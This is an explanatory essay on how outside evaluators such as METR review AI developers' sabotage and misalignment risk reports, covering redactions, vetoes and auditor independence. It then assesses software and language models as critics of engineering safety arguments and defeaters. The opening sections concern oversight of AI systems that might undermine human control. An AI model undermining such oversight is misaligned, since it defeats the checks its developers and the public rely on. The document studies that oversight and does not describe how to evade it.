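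METR had much more access for its first review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in October 2025. It read an unredacted version of the report and a draft internal critique by another Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected the report's argument to depend on, although it could not publish the answers. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

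METR also assessed the redactions in that report by their scope, their justification, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted material affected any disagreement. It considered them reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. This review helps outside readers, who can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result.

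Later reviews had different terms. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of one part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. By then, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". In November, METR used extensive internal data to review another part.

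| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's rights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's case, April 2026 | Public documents and a brief clarification | To comment on a draft |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report | To veto the review or redact any part |
| Anthropic's August report, automated research section, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive company data | To redact non-public information |

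A veto can reduce the value of a favourable review even if the reviewer is completely honest. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound safety cases and 30% of unsound ones, so one approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a company commissions three independent reviews and suppresses any unfavourable ones, readers will see at least one approval for 99.9% of sound cases and 66% of unsound ones. If they know only that there was at least one approval, the ratio falls to about 1.5. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. They also disclosed the veto, which at least lets readers allow for it.

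The right to redact is less damaging if reviewers can say that something is missing and whether it matters. In November, METR had the right to disclose both. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had similarly stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

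METR could give no such assurance for its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic had redacted so much. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders can't check this.

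The August report shows what readers can miss when they see only the public version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

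The public statement may have been accurate, but it did not show how small the margin was. Readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2, which would stay below two even after a large error, or 1.97, which a 2% error would push above it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, even full access to the evidence would not have settled whether the true figure was above or below two.

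### The promised auditors

More outside reviews are coming. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is already working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing the most capable models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

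Evaluators struggle to be independent when the company under review controls what they can see. METR is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest that it can't remove, but AI companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work may hesitate to offend that company. It can reduce this risk by agreeing on access and publication rights before the review begins, so that the company can't withdraw them if the findings are unwelcome.

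It is also unclear what the auditors should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees value in outsiders evaluating safety cases and auditing companies, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. An auditor's private approval would therefore do little to help other researchers find better methods, whereas DeepMind's published case let outsiders criticise its evidence and reasoning.

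## Software and language models as critics of safety arguments

Software could do some of the work that the outside reviewers did on DeepMind's safety case. A program can find in seconds a circular argument, an unsupported claim or two claims with the same label, because these faults show in the argument's structure. It can also find contradictions, but only after someone has written down which statements conflict. Judging whether a cage will keep hands out of the belts, however, requires knowledge of presses.

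### Turning an argument into logic

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe a tool that does this for Assurance 2.0 arguments. The person writing the argument breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment, such as the drive machinery, "cannot trap hands" and the factory. The tool turns evidence into facts and inference steps into rules, then submits the top claim as a question to s(CASP), a program that works back from a question to the facts that would settle it. If s(CASP) cannot derive the claim, the reviewer can run the negated question, and the output lists what prevented the derivation, including unresolved defeaters.

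Bloomfield and colleagues supply translation rules for arguments with defeaters. In their notation, one step of the press argument is:

`hands_safe :- cage_encloses_belts`

The symbol in the middle means "if". The inspection report supports the claim about the cage, so the program derives that hands are safe. A critic then objects that fitters take the cage off while the belts can still move, and the step becomes:

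`hands_safe :- cage_encloses_belts, -belts_exposed`

The minus sign means that the program must prove that the belts are not exposed. Having no proof that they are exposed is not enough, so the burden of proof stays with the author. The whole dispute about the press then runs like this:

| What the team adds | Can the program derive that hands are safe? |
|---|---|
| The inspection report | Yes |
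| The objection about fitters, not yet investigated | No |
| A test showing that the power cuts out when the cage opens | Yes |
| The objection that the flywheel keeps the belts moving | No |
| A measurement showing that the belts run on for eight seconds | No |

The last two rows have the same answer, even though the danger is only suspected in one and known in the other. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and say that a reader has to check whether the defeater is proved or still open.

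The translation also leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. The rules check that evidence is present but not whether it is good, so a report on a different press would also be accepted. The tool treats every inference step as sound until someone attaches a defeater, so an argument nobody has criticised gets the same result as one that has survived a hard review. The eight seconds affect the result only if somebody writes a rule about stopping times. If one author writes "cage" and another writes "guard", the program will treat them as different objects and may miss a contradiction.

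People can add rules about the argument's subject, as Murugesan and colleagues did for the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone. A consistency rule lists properties that cannot both hold, such as having no vulnerabilities and having residual security risks. An adequacy rule lists everything needed to support a claim. A completeness rule requires every object of one type to have the same property, and in the drone example it revealed a security assessment that nobody had recorded as complete.

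For the press, an engineer could write a rule that the motor must not restart if a power cut has unlocked the cage. The rule would catch two designs that are reasonable separately but dangerous together. An engineer who can write that rule has already thought of the hazard, so the benefit comes later, when someone changes the argument and the program checks it again with almost no effort.

Murugesan and colleagues describe no rule that compares the sources of two argument legs. A rule that flags legs citing the same document would be easy to write. It would flag the fault tree and the tests, which both rely on Issue 3 of the controls description, provided the author had recorded that source under both.

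Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases, but they do not say how many faults the method found. They also point out that, in the argument that Tim is a safe driver, a letter praising his driving might mention a minor accident missing from the official record. The program could catch the contradiction only if somebody had read the letter and entered the accident as a fact.

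### Defeaters written by language models

By 2024, researchers were testing language models as critics of safety arguments. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) credits one early project, CoDefeater, with preliminary success.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment on two industrial arguments. One, with 317 nodes, was for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The other, with 506 nodes, was for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. GPT-4 wrote 171 defeaters for nine fragments of these arguments. Each was supposed to state what was wrong, where in the argument the fault lay and why it mattered. One defeater was that the CERN argument relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous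 beam loss and assumed that this system would always give a warning in time.

Viger (2025), in a talk of the same title, reported that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. The developers of the two arguments confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors, so some defeaters were evidently specific but not right.

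That may still be a good use of an engineer's time. Eight practitioners who tried the method on their own work found the defeaters easy to review and added about 32% of them to their cases. They found the method especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from people and about 30% only from the model.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are relatively harmless here, because an invented doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than overconfident. This is true of a single defeater, but engineers who take the model's list to be complete may stop looking for others and become overconfident. Invented doubts also cause more trouble under Assurance 2.0, where any open defeater keeps the top claim from being accepted. Barrett and colleagues warn that the order in which a team tackles defeaters can greatly change the effort required.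 A model can produce a hundred defeaters overnight, so somebody has to sort them before the team starts work on them.

### Whether people agree on what is a good defeater

Sorting them is harder than it sounds. Reviewers of the GPT-4 defeaters gave each part 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues calculated how far two of the reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

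| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 explanations (56%) of why the cruise control defeaters mattered. Two people handing out marks at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 57%, which is why kappa is low. Chance agreement is high partly because both reviewers gave most of the explanations a 2. Although the reviewers agreed on more than half of the explanations, the low kappa means that their marks are a poor guide to which explanations were better.

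Rohlinger and colleagues then tried to automate the marking. They trained classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had marked the same way. They tested the classifiers mainly on defeaters where the reviewers had disagreed. Their preferred version had an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1). The same version scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against either reviewer alone.

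The higher figure appears to count a mark as correct if it matches either reviewer. When two reviewers disagree and nearly all their marks are 1 or 2, almost any answer will match one of them. Rohlinger and colleagues also found that the classifier agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but they had chosen the test defeaters largely because the reviewers disagreed about them. The classifier's kappa with each reviewer was 0.34 on what was wrong in the cruise control argument. In the other tests of "what" and "why", it was between −0.09 and 0.10, which is close to chance.

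The classifier gave the top mark to 40 of the 42 explanations in the cruise control test and 46 of the 50 in the CERN test, so it would not save anyone much reading. It would be better to train it to predict the developers' verdicts on whether each doubt was justified, because a reviewer can give full marks to an objection that is clear and specific but wrong.

### Which faults the models find

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four arguments using the steps in the GSN standard. One researcher rated all 960 reviews for usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When given step-by-step instructions, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 1.55 and 1.9 on checking whether the argument was well-formed. It averaged between 2.7 and 3 on criticism and defeat.

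The models were therefore most useful at a job that ordinary software already does, and they did it imperfectly. They sometimes missed unsupported claims, and they failed to list every duplicate label even when instructed to. In an argument about a painkiller pump, two different claims had the same label and only one lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported. A simple program would not make these mistakes, so it makes sense to run one first and then give the language model a well-formed argument.

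Neither experiment sorted its results by coverage, dependence, directness or the other attributes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters into rebutting, undermining and undercutting, but not by the criterion the argument fails. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found that some researchers use "defeater" to mean hazards and failure conditions instead of flaws in reasoning. A model that lists hazards may help with coverage without examining the argument.

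The few published examples tend to concern coverage. In one of Viger's, the objection is that the argument had not considered whether the cruise control can cope with wrong inputs from its sensors. DeepSeek-R1 came closer to dependence when it identified two claims about a self-driving system that rested on the same test logs. But it objected only that the logs might not cover both design and operation, and did not address whether one error in them would invalidate both claims. It also gave no reason to think that the logs were incomplete, so its objection is barely a defeater by Pollock's definition.

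This pattern seems likely because a model can suggest a missing hazard from general knowledge, but it needs the underlying documents to find that two analysts used the same faulty drawing, or that a test measured holding torque when the claim was about a moving belt. Yu and colleagues gave their models only the text of the argument, and some of the models' criticisms concerned documents they had not been given. A model given only a fragment of an argument also cannot detect a source shared with another part. This is still a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test by sorting the 171 defeaters that Viger and colleagues have published in full by criterion.

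### Which results are probably out of date

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-4.1, dates from spring 2025. Today's best models are far more capable, so the rates of invented elements, missed duplicates and vague suggestions are probably too high for them, and the 25% of defeaters that developers confirmed may be too low. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI for this work, will have to justify not using it.

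Other findings depend less on the model. A better model still cannot compare documents that nobody gives it, and people will still disagree about which doubts are worth raising. Better models can also still make the same mistakes as each other, which matters whenever one language model drafts a safety case and another checks it.

### Trivial defeaters and defeater cards

Trivial doubts can inflate a safety argument's score, and better models may make this problem worse. The keypad team had eliminated four of its six doubts, a score of 4|6. If a model supplies ten trivial doubts and the team answers them all, the score becomes 14|16. Many readers will find the second score more reassuring, even though the two serious doubts remain and the keypad is no safer.

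Some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and describe "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selects defeaters to make its argument look robust.

Their remedy is a standard card for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The card records who or what found the doubt, the reasons to believe it, the assumptions behind it and how serious it is. It also records when and where the doubt applies, how the team responded, and what risk remains. If a team dismisses a doubt, the card should give the reason. A reviewer can then ignore the total and look at the severe doubts. The cards would also give a language model some of the context that Yu's models lacked.

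Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to examples but have not yet tested them with users. They accept that a team could still fill in cards for minor issues and leave out the serious ones. The cards also take time to complete, which may discourage people from recording vague early suspicions worth following up.

For example, one drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to detect other aircraft. Its safety argument relies on the assumption that several sensors provide redundancy. The card records the objection that if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors they share. This is a doubt about dependence, and the card lists its source as flight data, not a language model. The team responded by stopping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which addresses glare but not poor calibration. A reviewer can see this mismatch quickly because the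 card puts the reason and the response on the same page.
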